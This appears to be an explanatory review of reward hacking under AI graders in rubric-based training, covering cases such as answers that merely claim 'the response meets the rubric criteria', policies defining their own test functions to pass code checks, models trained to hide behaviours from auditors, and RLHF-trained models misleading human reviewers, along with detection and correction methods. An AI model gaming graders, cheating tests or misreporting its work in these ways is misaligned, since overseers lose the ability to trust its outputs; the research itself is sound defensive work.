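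The agent cost about five cents per run, so cost is not a reason to skip reading the logs. People can use the same method by identifying a suspicious pattern in late, high-scoring answers, counting it at widely spaced steps, finding where it starts to rise, and then reading the answers around that point. Comparing only the first and last steps isn't enough. In a development run with a different underlying model, the agent did this and dated the hacking to step 631, although it had begun around step 116.

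All six runs in the evaluation contained hacking, so it couldn't measure a false-alarm rate. The planted tricks left recognisable phrases or layouts, which are easier to count than a slant in the choice of facts. The other version of the agent identified the start of self-praise on health questions to within one step but got the cause wrong, describing the trick as a format template. A developer who trusted that description might have corrected the wrong bias.

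### Answers that only claim to satisfy the rubric

Self-praise can also develop when no one has deliberately added a bonus for it. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to prepare a model for rubric training on science questions. In the first, the model learned to imitate complete answers that a larger model had written while seeing the rubric. In the second, it wrote its own answers and learned from the larger model's predictions of which next words were likely at each point. Both models then trained on rubric scores from Qwen3-32B.

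During rubric training, the first model increasingly described its answers instead of supplying the content. When asked for a physics derivation, it said it had presented the steps and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The grader gave this answer full marks but gave only 0.648 to the second model, which wrote out explicit formulas for the same question.

To measure how much of the reward came from such claims, the researchers used a regrading test:

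1. A keyword search flags answers that mention the rubric or describe their own correctness, structure or length.
2. The same grader marks the flagged answers again, with instructions to give no credit for claims alone and to quote the text that satisfies each content criterion.
3. A criterion loses its credit if the quoted text is missing, is only a heading, or merely asks for the content.

At step 600, the search flagged 75.2% of the first model's answers, and regrading them cut the model's average score from 0.830 to 0.404. The new instructions alone lowered it to 0.422, so the grader could recognise empty claims when told to look for them. Checking the quotations accounted for the rest of the drop.

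For the second model, the search flagged 1.7% of answers, and the average score fell from 0.894 to 0.889. This suggests that the model made few such claims, but it doesn't show that the stricter instructions treat honest answers fairly, because the grader didn't regrade the other 98.3%. A developer using this test should also regrade a random sample of unflagged answers.

The keyword search finds only tricks that someone has thought of. In another run, Wang, Shi and colleagues no longer told the larger model to maximise its rubric score when writing the example answers. The smaller model then learned a different trick, which was to write instructions for an answer instead of the answer itself. It told the reader to provide a quantitative example, for instance, but gave none. The researchers needed a new search rule to detect this, and regrading lowered the smaller model's score from 0.677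 to 0.362.

Tied scores can be a warning sign, and monitoring them takes no extra work. At step 600 of the first run, all eight answers received full marks for 41.2% of prompts. Many answers lacked the required content, but the rubric could no longer separate them from good ones.

### Can AI models check an AI grader?

A reference panel is also made up of AI models, so it may share the training grader's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by comparing the graders' verdicts with those of medical and science experts, who had marked whether answers met about 3,200 criteria in each subject. The table gives macro-F1 scores. For "pass" verdicts, F1 combines the share of the grader's passes that the experts also passed with the share of the experts' passes that the grader also passed. Macro-F1 averages this with the F1 for "fail" verdicts, so a grader can't score well by passing everything.

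| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak training grader) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong training grader) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 (panel) | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (panel) | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (panel) | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Unanimous rejection by the panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The results support using the panel to check the weak grader, which agreed with the experts less than any panel member did. They give much less support for using it to check the strong grader, which agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did. The panel rejected 15–21% of the strong grader's new credits, and some of those rejections may be mistakes.

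The researchers call their exploitation rates lower bounds because a credit counts as wrong only if all three panel members reject it. The rates would be lower bounds if experts almost always agreed with unanimous rejections. A macro-F1 of about 80 doesn't show that they do, since it combines several kinds of error. The experts also marked answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had not been trained to score well with these graders. The panel could be less reliable on answers from a policy that has learned over hundreds of training steps what a grader will accept.

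Adding graders helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured the errors of nine graders and found an average correlation of 0.39 between pairs. The nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent graders, by the formula for correlated graders given earlier. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the test items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. Three graders with the same correlation would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones.

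A policy can learn to fool a reference grader that it never trained against. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies with graders that had learned from a stronger model's reasoning. The policies earned high scores from that stronger model, and in one case from GPT-4.1 too, with answers that the researchers found plainly bad when they read them. If the training grader has learned from the reference grader, agreement between them is weak evidence of quality.

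*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of grader errors and similar failures, and lists hacking of the reference grader as an open problem. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a trusted score alongside the training reward, and measuring both kinds of grader error on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. They also warn that several central results, including those of Mahmoud and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, rest on one training run per setting or one pairing of policy and grader. The gap between a training grader and its panel could therefore differ considerably in another run, even with the same models and rubrics.

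## Tracing and correcting a bias that got through

A grader bias can pass an audit, go unnoticed during training and reach users. Developers then have to trace an odd behavior in the finished model back to the reward that caused it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such investigation of ChatGPT.

### OpenAI's goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. This did not look alarming at the time, because a goblin in a metaphor is harmless and no test score had fallen.

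The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, so OpenAI looked at where they appeared. Many were in responses to users who had chosen "Nerdy", an optional personality whose instructions called for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", which made goblins about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it. OpenAI suspected its personality training, because an internet fashion would have spread more evenly.

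Next, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, favouring the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets.

Answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, which this reward was meant to favour. Scoring each answer with and without the creature would have shown how much the word itself raised the reward, but OpenAI reports no such test. It also doesn't state what kind of grader produced the reward, which could have been an AI grader with written instructions or a reward model fitted to human comparisons.

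The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the model also mentioned goblins without them. OpenAI tracked these mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions. This fits Yue and Vance's finding that much smaller models carried a rewarded form of answer over to new questions.

OpenAI thinks that reused answers then strengthened the habit. Developers often fine-tune a model on answers that a model wrote during earlier training. If the reward has made goblins more common in those answers, the next round of training starts from a higher share. Suppose that a phrase appears in 1% of answers and that each round starts where the last one ended and multiplies the phrase's odds by 2.72, as in the earlier example with $\beta b = 1$. The share then rises to 2.7%, then 7%, then 17%.

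A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. It also showed that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A filter that removed every example mentioning an animal would therefore have discarded good data.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress the mentions. Retiring the personality where a habit began is not enough once the habit has spread. OpenAI gives no figures for a model trained entirely after the fixes, so it is unclear how well they worked.

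### Comparing one training run with others

A model's habit is easier to recognise when similar models lack it. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a model whose answers earned suspiciously high scores from GPT-4o. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, 59% of its answers contained headings and 55% contained invented "Key context" sections. No other training run exceeded 22% for headings or 13% for the invented sections.

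To test whether the format was causing the higher score, the author had GPT-4o add headings and bullet points to every model's answers without changing their content, then graded them again. If the other models' scores rise to match the suspected model's, the format explains its lead. A developer who repeats this test should use a different model for the rewriting, because GPT-4o may favor its own wording regardless of format.

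### When nobody knows what to look for

Both of these searches started from a visible habit. *AuditBench* (2026) tests whether auditors can find a hidden one. It contains 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as deferring to users or opposing AI regulation, and not to admit it when asked. An AI agent investigates each model with a choice of tools. The most useful tools had another model write many varied prompts for the model under investigation. Some tools that found good evidence on their own did not help the agent, which still had to decide what the evidence meant.

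The agent found behaviours more easily in models that had learned them from documents than in those that had learned them from example conversations. A grader's bias also reaches the policy through answers, so it may be one of the harder behaviours to find.

Developers who still have the model from before training can compare it with the trained one. In diff mining, they run both models on the same ordinary text and list the words that the newer model predicts more strongly. "Goblin" would probably have stood out on such a list. A blind spot like the one for capitals of former states would be harder to recognise, because the list might show that "I don't know" had become more likely, but not for which questions.

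### Repairing the rubric

Once developers know which feature earned the undeserved reward, they can correct the reward by subtracting the penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose. Other corrections change the rubric, the training method or the grader. Researchers have tested most of these on new training runs, so the results are better evidence for how to prevent the bias from recurring than for how to repair a model that already has it.

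A rubric can be at fault because it leaves something out. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, give the example of a question about the capital of France with a rubric that checks only whether the answer names Paris. An answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. Their method looks for such answers before training:

1. An attacker model writes an answer that satisfies the rubric but contains a serious defect.
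2. The grader checks that the answer gets full marks, and a separate model confirms the defect.
3. A repair model revises the rubric so that the answer loses marks, and a reviewer model checks that the other criteria are still sound.

This cycle runs up to seven times for each rubric, or until three rounds in a row bring no accepted change.

The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. The repaired rubrics ranked the pairs correctly 77.1% of the time, against 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly and 74.0% for the best rival method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answers. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria, so the gain came from better criteria rather than a longer list.

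Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three small policies on rubrics for 2,000 prompts. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of the 15 combinations of policy and measure. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the best rival won slightly more comparisons on one benchmark, 40.0% against 39.6%, but after a correction for answer length the rival fell behind, 31.9% against 33.6%. This suggests that the rival's policy had gained more from padding. However, this is indirect evidence of reward hacking, and an AI model, GPT-4.1, judged all the answers.

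The method needs many model calls for each rubric, but only once, before training. If the model that confirms defects makes a mistake, a false requirement can enter the rubric, and the policy will learn to satisfy it.

### Combining the criteria differently

A rubric that adds up points can reward bad answers even when its criteria are good, because an answer can miss the decision that matters and make up the points with unrequested advice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines this problem in models trained to answer medical questions. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", one policy wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the criteria that physicians had written for the case.

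The proposed correction, protocol-level rubrics, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out an emergency or deciding where to send the patient. A group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $q_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, and $w_k$ is the group's total weight. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's points.

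In an invented example, three criteria about an emergency are worth 2 points each, and three about home care are worth 1 point each. Answer A meets all of them except the one about calling an ambulance. Answer B meets only the three emergency criteria. Adding the points gives A 7/9 and B 6/9, so A wins even though it leaves out the ambulance. With grouping, A loses all six emergency points for missing one of those criteria, so it gets 3/9 while B still gets 6/9.

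The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with several versions of the reward and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on physicians' criteria that were not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave both scores.

| Model or reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
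|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Training on the sum of the criteria cut appropriateness by more than half, and making the answers 42% shorter barely helped. Mahmoud and colleagues attributed a similar decline to what their rubrics left out. In this experiment, the criteria stayed the same in every row except the last, and changing only how they were combined recovered about a third of the loss.

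Having the grader read the whole rubric and give one overall score worked as well as the full method and needs no grouping, so developers could try it first, at least for medical advice. In science, where the criteria required real derivations, this approach recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for the protocol-level rubric.

None of these corrections brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. Points from different groups still add up, so extra material can still raise the reward. Answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. Some of the untrained model's lead comes from cautious answers that met few of the detailed criteria. Fine-tuning the model on example answers, with no reward, did raise appropriateness to 66.3. But it worsened performance elsewhere, including a 12-point drop on a graduate-level science test for the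 8-billion-parameter version. A developer who needs only a medical assistant might accept that loss.

The researchers also showed how to detect the problem before training, by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measuring how the reward changed. With the sum of criteria, mentioning a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. With the protocol-level rubric, the first edit raised the reward by 2.2 points and the second lowered it by 2.2. The researchers didn't measure the training cost of grading with these longer instructions.

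### Dropping criteria at random

A policy can more easily learn to game a criterion that always counts. A generic criterion such as "well organised" may appear in the rubrics for thousands of prompts, so a policy that opens every answer with a tidy list can earn credit on all of them. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves out a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All the answers to a prompt are graded on the same remaining criteria, so their scores are still comparable.

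The method makes a lead that depends on one criterion less reliable. Suppose an answer leads its group's average by $l_k$ points on criterion $k$, and each criterion has a probability $f$ of being left out. Before GRPO rescales the scores, the answer's total lead has

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k l_k, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k l_k^2$$

When half the criteria are dropped at random, an answer that leads by 4 points on one criterion and an answer that leads by 1 point on each of four criteria both keep an average lead of 2 points. The standard deviation is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second, so training gets a steadier signal from the answer that is better on more criteria. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this only as an intuition. The average reward for a trick is still positive, so dropout should slow the learning of tricks but not prevent it.

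Their experiments support this. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger grader that costs about 20 times as much, scored Qwen's answers on a separate benchmark. The table shows these scores.

| Subject | Criteria dropped | Best score | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
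| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout left the best score almost unchanged but reduced the later decline. It requires no extra calls to the grader and only a small change to the reward code. In both subjects, though, stopping ordinary training at its best score would have given a model that scored higher than the dropout run's later average. Dropout is therefore most useful when developers can't check frequently with a reference panel. Most settings had only one training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

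Dropping 20–50% of the criteria worked about as well as ordinary training or better, but dropping 60% did slightly worse. An alternative method that gave more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differed most reduced the late medical score to 27.0. This may be because the policy was learning to exploit those criteria.

Random dropping also works poorly if a rubric has overlapping criteria. If two criteria measure the same thing, dropping half of all criteria at random removes both only about a quarter of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues got better results by grouping similar criteria and dropping them together.

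### Checking the answers that matter most

Sending every answer to a better grader would avoid many errors but is often too expensive. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied which answers to check when the budget is limited. The cheap check was a set of program tests, not an AI grader. In the LeetCode experiment, the policy could cheat on programming problems by defining its own test function. The problems' real tests served as the strong check.

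GRPO gives an undetected cheat the largest advantage when few other answers in its group pass, as on the hard problems that Lyu and colleagues used. In a group of 16, the cheat's advantage is 3.75 if it is the only pass and 0.56 if 12 answers pass. The researchers therefore checked whole groups, starting with those that had the fewest passes.

They also changed the reward for a detected cheat. A pass earned 3.5 and an ordinary failure 0.5. If all the passes in a group are cheats and each gets 0.5 once caught, every answer has the same score and the policy learns nothing. They instead gave a caught cheat

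$$2 \times 0.5 - 3.5 = -2.5$$

which is as far below an ordinary failure as a pass is above it. The group's advantages then have the same size as before but the opposite sign, so training moves the policy away from cheating.

Training started from a version of Qwen3-4B that was already cheating in about 24% of its answers. When the researchers had a budget to check a third of the passing answers, cheating fell to nearly zero within about ten steps in all three runs. When they checked groups in random order with the same penalty, cheating rose to 36–52% by the last ten steps, close to the 53% with no checks. Random checking also used about twice as many checks, because the budget depends on the number of passing answers and the cheating answers kept passing.

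The size of the penalty mattered just as much. When the researchers checked the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step, 46% of answers late in training were cheats if a caught cheat got the ordinary failure score, compared with 0.04% if it got −2.5.

Checking 20% of the passes was also enough, but at 10%, cheating reached 40–45%. On a second task, an arithmetic puzzle, the method used 28% as many checks as a full audit, and the trained model's accuracy on new problems stayed within about two points of what a full audit achieved.

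These results depend on a strong check that is nearly always right. If a stronger AI grader replaced it, the policy could learn to exploit that grader's blind spots. Rubric scores would also need a pass threshold. The runs lasted only 40 steps, so cheating might return in longer training. Still, this is the only one of these corrections tested on a policy that had already learned to cheat.

### Changing how the policy learns

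Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave the grader and the rubric alone and change the training objective. They argue that many hacks lie on sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change in an answer greatly changes its score. For example, odd formatting might confuse a grader into accepting a wrong answer. The gradient measures how quickly the average reward changes as training adjusts the model's parameters, so they subtract a penalty for steep gradients:

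$$\max_{\phi}\; J(\phi) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla_{\phi} J(\phi) \rVert^2$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, $\phi$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike a KL penalty, this one doesn't hold the policy close to the starting model.

They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on school mathematics problems. The grader was a small Qwen2.5 model that could see the correct answer. The table gives the trained models' true accuracy on test problems.

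| Correction | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a correction, training with the AI grader almost destroyed the larger model's ability to solve the problems. In the smaller model's runs, the policy learned to fool the grader with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. Gradient regularization prevented this and beat the KL penalty at both sizes. But the larger model reached 72.9% with no correction when a program checked its answers instead. Where the task allows it, replacing the grader with a program is therefore better than correcting for the grader's errors.

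On a harder set of mathematics problems, the method made each training step only about 1% longer. It raised the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

The method's main weakness is that a wrong reward may not have a sharp peak. If a grader gives a modest bonus for headings on every prompt, the reward may be fairly flat around answers with headings, and the penalty could steer the policy toward them. Ackermann and colleagues warn that this could happen, though they didn't see it in their experiments. They also found that the gradient grew when reward hacking began, so a sudden rise is a useful warning, but a small gradient doesn't show that the reward is right.

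Another way to change the learning is to optimise a written prompt and leave the model's parameters alone. Any trick then has to appear in the prompt, where a person can read and delete it. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) reports that in one task, the tricks included filling a section meant for criticism with a preset phrase such as "This is valid". This approach can't replace reinforcement learning when the model needs an ability that instructions alone can't give it.

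### Adding a second grader

Developers may want to keep a cheap or fast grader and have another model correct it. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-72B as the first grader. A second model read its reasoning and verdict, then gave the final verdict. The questions contained four kinds of misleading cues: a claim that most people chose a certain answer, an expert's endorsement, an irrelevant remark, and the user's own opinion.

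Without a reviewer, the grader's accuracy on test questions was 80.5%. Having GPT-4o review every verdict raised it to 82.4%. Choosing the reviewer separately for each kind of cue, based on a few labelled examples, raised it to 88.4%. Nearly all of this further gain came from using GLM-5 when the user had stated an opinion.

A model that resists a bias well on its own can still be bad at reviewing another model's verdicts. Working alone, Kimi-K2.5 was right 87.5% of the time when it faced claims about the majority. When it reviewed Qwen's verdicts on those questions, accuracy fell to 40.0%, from the 83.0% Qwen had scored without review. Developers therefore have to test the two models together, on the kind of bias they want to correct.

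The chosen reviewers clearly helped with expert endorsements and users' opinions, but not with the other two cues, where Qwen was already right at least 90% of the time. The method also assumes that developers know which kind of cue a question contains, and it roughly doubles the time for each verdict. Wang, Lou and colleagues tested the verdicts but did not train a policy on them. A policy could learn to fool both models, and as Yue and Vance showed with a majority vote, graders from different families can make the same mistakes.

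### Penalties that backfire

The most direct response to a bad habit is to add a penalty for it, but as the list grows, penalties can overlap and punish the same flaw twice. Suppose one penalty takes 0.2 from an answer's score for needless headings and another takes 0.2 for excessive formatting. An answer with needless headings could then lose 0.4, which may be enough to discourage useful headings too. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a system in which a language model compares each proposed penalty with the existing list and rejects it if it overlaps with one already there. The model is instructed to reject doubtful cases, which keeps the list short but could leave a new trick unpenalized because it resembles an old one.

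A penalty can also push the policy towards a different trick. In an experiment Nagori reported in November 2026, a penalty on format raised the rate of verbatim copying to 0.99, compared with 0.27 when cleaning was the only correction. A developer who measured only the format could have counted the penalty as a success. Lyu and colleagues also saw another trick replace one they had blocked. After adding a penalty, developers therefore need to read a fresh sample of high-scoring answers as well as measure how often the penalised habit occurs.

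### Matching a correction to a symptom

The experiments used different tasks, models and graders, so the sizes of their gains can't be compared directly. The table is a guide to what to try first.

| Symptom | First correction | Check that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| A word or phrase keeps spreading | Remove the reward that favours it and filter reused answers | Count it in the next model, including outside the setting where it began |
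| Headings and lists are much more common than in similar models | Convert all answers to one format before grading | Have people compare the content of old and new answers |
| Answers cover more points but miss the main one | Give one overall score, or group the criteria | Score answers on criteria that training never used |
| Answers with serious defects get full marks | Write more such answers and repair the rubric | Test the new rubric on defective answers that the repair did not use |
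| The training grader's score rises while a reference panel's falls | Go back to the version with the panel's best score, then try dropping 30–50% of the criteria | Compare the panel's scores late in the new run |
| Answers pass a cheap check but fail a reliable one | Check groups with the fewest passes and score cheats below ordinary failures | Run the reliable check on every answer to a set of new problems |
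| The grader's score jumps while true accuracy collapses | Use a program as the grader, or add gradient regularization | Measure accuracy on new problems with known answers |
| The grader gives in to users' opinions | Add a second grader chosen for this bias | Test the pair on new labelled examples |
| The model refuses one kind of question | Correct the grader's verdicts on that kind and retrain | Ask new questions of the same kind |

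## Deciding which judgements people keep

OpenAI traced the goblins in its models' answers to a faulty reward because users had complained and a safety researcher remembered seeing the word. As graders take over labelling, fewer people read a model's answers, and such lucky discoveries become less likely. Developers then have to decide which judgements people should keep making. Supporters of AI feedback argue that people keep control by writing the rules. Some of the researchers who developed the method also warn that people may no longer see what the model does.

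### The case for delegation

Lilian Weng told VentureBeat that vague instructions fail with people too. If labellers pick the safer of two answers, the result depends on what each thinks "safe" means. Clearer instructions amount to the same rules a model would get. Weng added that OpenAI spent a lot of time discussing the details of a policy with its labellers in mind, and that the policy could have changed by the end.

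Rules are also quicker to correct than labels. Mu and colleagues report that collecting good human labels took weekly audits and repeated explanations, such as what "diverse" answers meant. They also report that changing the instructions could mean discarding labels and starting again.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) argue in *Constitutional AI* for rules that people can read. They replaced human labels for harmlessness with about ten written principles. Training on human feedback typically uses tens of thousands of labels, and outsiders learn little from them even when they are published, because nobody can summarise their combined effect. Outsiders can read ten principles and object to one of them. In Anthropic's earlier labels, crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, a preference the company did not want. The resulting assistant often refused controversial questions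 and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation.

Delegation can also spare workers some unpleasant material. Bai and colleagues hope to need fewer people to try to trick models into writing harmful text. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite reports that content moderators and safety labellers repeatedly see violent and abusive material, with high daily quotas and little mental health support. An AI grader reduces this exposure but doesn't end it, because people still have to label harmful answers to test the grader.

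Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* presents the method as a successful example of scalable oversight, the use of AI to help people supervise AI, because the model became less harmful without any human data on harmlessness. People still supplied the helpfulness labels, and crowdworkers compared the finished models.

### What people stop seeing

Bai and colleagues also state the main objection to their method, which is that needing less human feedback makes it easier for developers to release systems that people have not thoroughly tested and observed. Those systems may fail in unforeseen ways. They add that automating supervision could obscure how decisions are made. In a policy memo, Anthropic cautions that the method does not replace robust testing before release.

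A person who labels an answer applies a standard and also reads what the model wrote. Developers can write the standard down as rules, but a grader does not read the answer in the same way. A labeller may notice an odd habit that the instructions never mention, while a grader that answers yes or no to 21 statements can't report a problem outside them. For example, the decline in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model showed up only when graders judged its answers without the rubric.

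But human labelling doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a problem. Each labeller sees only a few answers at a time, and in OpenAI's experiment with human safety data, nobody realised that the labels contained too few bad refusals until training had finished. Delegating the labelling to an AI therefore removes an opportunity for oversight that developers did not always use. They can restore it by using some of the time saved to read answers themselves.

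*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an automated system that adopted grading instructions that nobody had read and that any reader would have rejected. A model repeatedly rewrote the instructions for a grader that scored code from 1 to 5, and the system kept the version whose scores came closest to a set of reference scores. One rewrite deleted the entire rubric, so the grader returned prose without ratings and the software silently recorded a 3 for everything. Because 3 was close to the average reference score, the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the rewrite as an improvement.

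The risk grows when one model writes the rubric, grades the answers and evaluates the result, because the same omission can pass through all three stages. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured part of this effect in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by using some models' answers to mark other models' answers. The marking models overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They also understated the accuracy of stronger models, whose correct answers they sometimes marked as wrong.

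*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) goes further and argues that this circularity makes the evaluation invalid. That claim is too sweeping, because OpenAI's researchers broadly confirmed the automatic results for rule-based rewards when they judged answers without knowing which model wrote them. But without their check, nobody would have known whether to trust those results.

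### Flaws in human labels

Human labels are an imperfect standard for judging a grader. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared individual raters' scores with the average of their colleagues' scores on six public collections of essays, dialogues and answers. The raters matched the rounded average only 51–73% of the time.

Models may also learn to exploit human judgement. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long stories or to write programs. For the story questions, they used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and the other on preferences from a public chatbot site. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how people had checked code in a pilot study. They then hired people to judge answers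 to 250 questions per task, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Reviewers' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

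Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but people approved of their answers more often. The trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the story experiment and described them in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The software had cut the stories so short that, according to GPT-4o, about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The policy could therefore rarely work out the right answer. The reward models were not given the stories at all, so they could only judge whether an argument sounded convincing.

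The researchers repeated the training with the general reward model, full stories, a newer base model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. They blame the original hacking entirely on the missing text, but when they removed the text again in a control run and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and didn't fall as the reward rose. The newer model or the step-by-step reasoning must therefore have made some difference. They did not repeat the tests with human reviewers, and they retrained a model in only one of the three settings.

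The original researchers defend their setup as realistic in a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They say that training software often shortens text, and that hiding the story simulates reviewers who have no time to check a long source. But a developer with a working pipeline would try to avoid both problems, so the experiment is weak evidence about ordinary training on human feedback.

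The study is more useful as a warning about graders that can't check the facts. The human reviewers, unlike the reward models, had a passage to consult, but they still accepted far more wrong answers after the policy was trained. A bad automatic reward can therefore make a policy's answers harder for people to judge. Developers who rely on human review to catch a grader's mistakes can't assume reviewers will be as accurate after training as before.

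Working conditions could bias human labels too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional support. If 20% of labels came from strained raters, and strain moved those raters' preferences by 15 points, the overall shift would be 3 points, as in the researchers' earlier example. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove this bias. The hypothesis is plausible but untested. Most public evidence of strain concerns content moderation, and nobody outside the companies can check how preferences change as raters see more distressing material.

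### Why shared errors matter

A short calculation shows how much shared errors weaken a majority vote. Suppose five raters each err on 10% of answers. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong about the same answer is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.1)^k(0.9)^{5-k} \approx 0.009$$

or 0.9%. If all five always make the same errors, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, just like one rater. Now suppose half of each rater's errors come from a misleading sentence in the instructions, so that everyone gets the same 5% of answers wrong. The majority is then wrong about 5.1% of the time. Voting removes nearly all of the separate errors and none of the shared ones.

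People who work from the same instructions share errors too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide as much information as about 48 independent raters. The correlation is an assumption, since nobody has published a measurement for this kind of work.

The correlation between AI models' errors is well documented. Kim and colleagues studied multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Replacing an old grader with a better one may therefore reduce the number of mistakes but make the remaining ones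 harder for another model to catch.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with rubrics. They compared ordinary language-model graders with two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts and write no text. The decision models were much cheaper, and the researchers expected their different design to produce different mistakes. The language models repeated 96.0% of one decision model's most confident errors and 86.5% of the other's. If the errors had been independent, the language models would have repeated about half.

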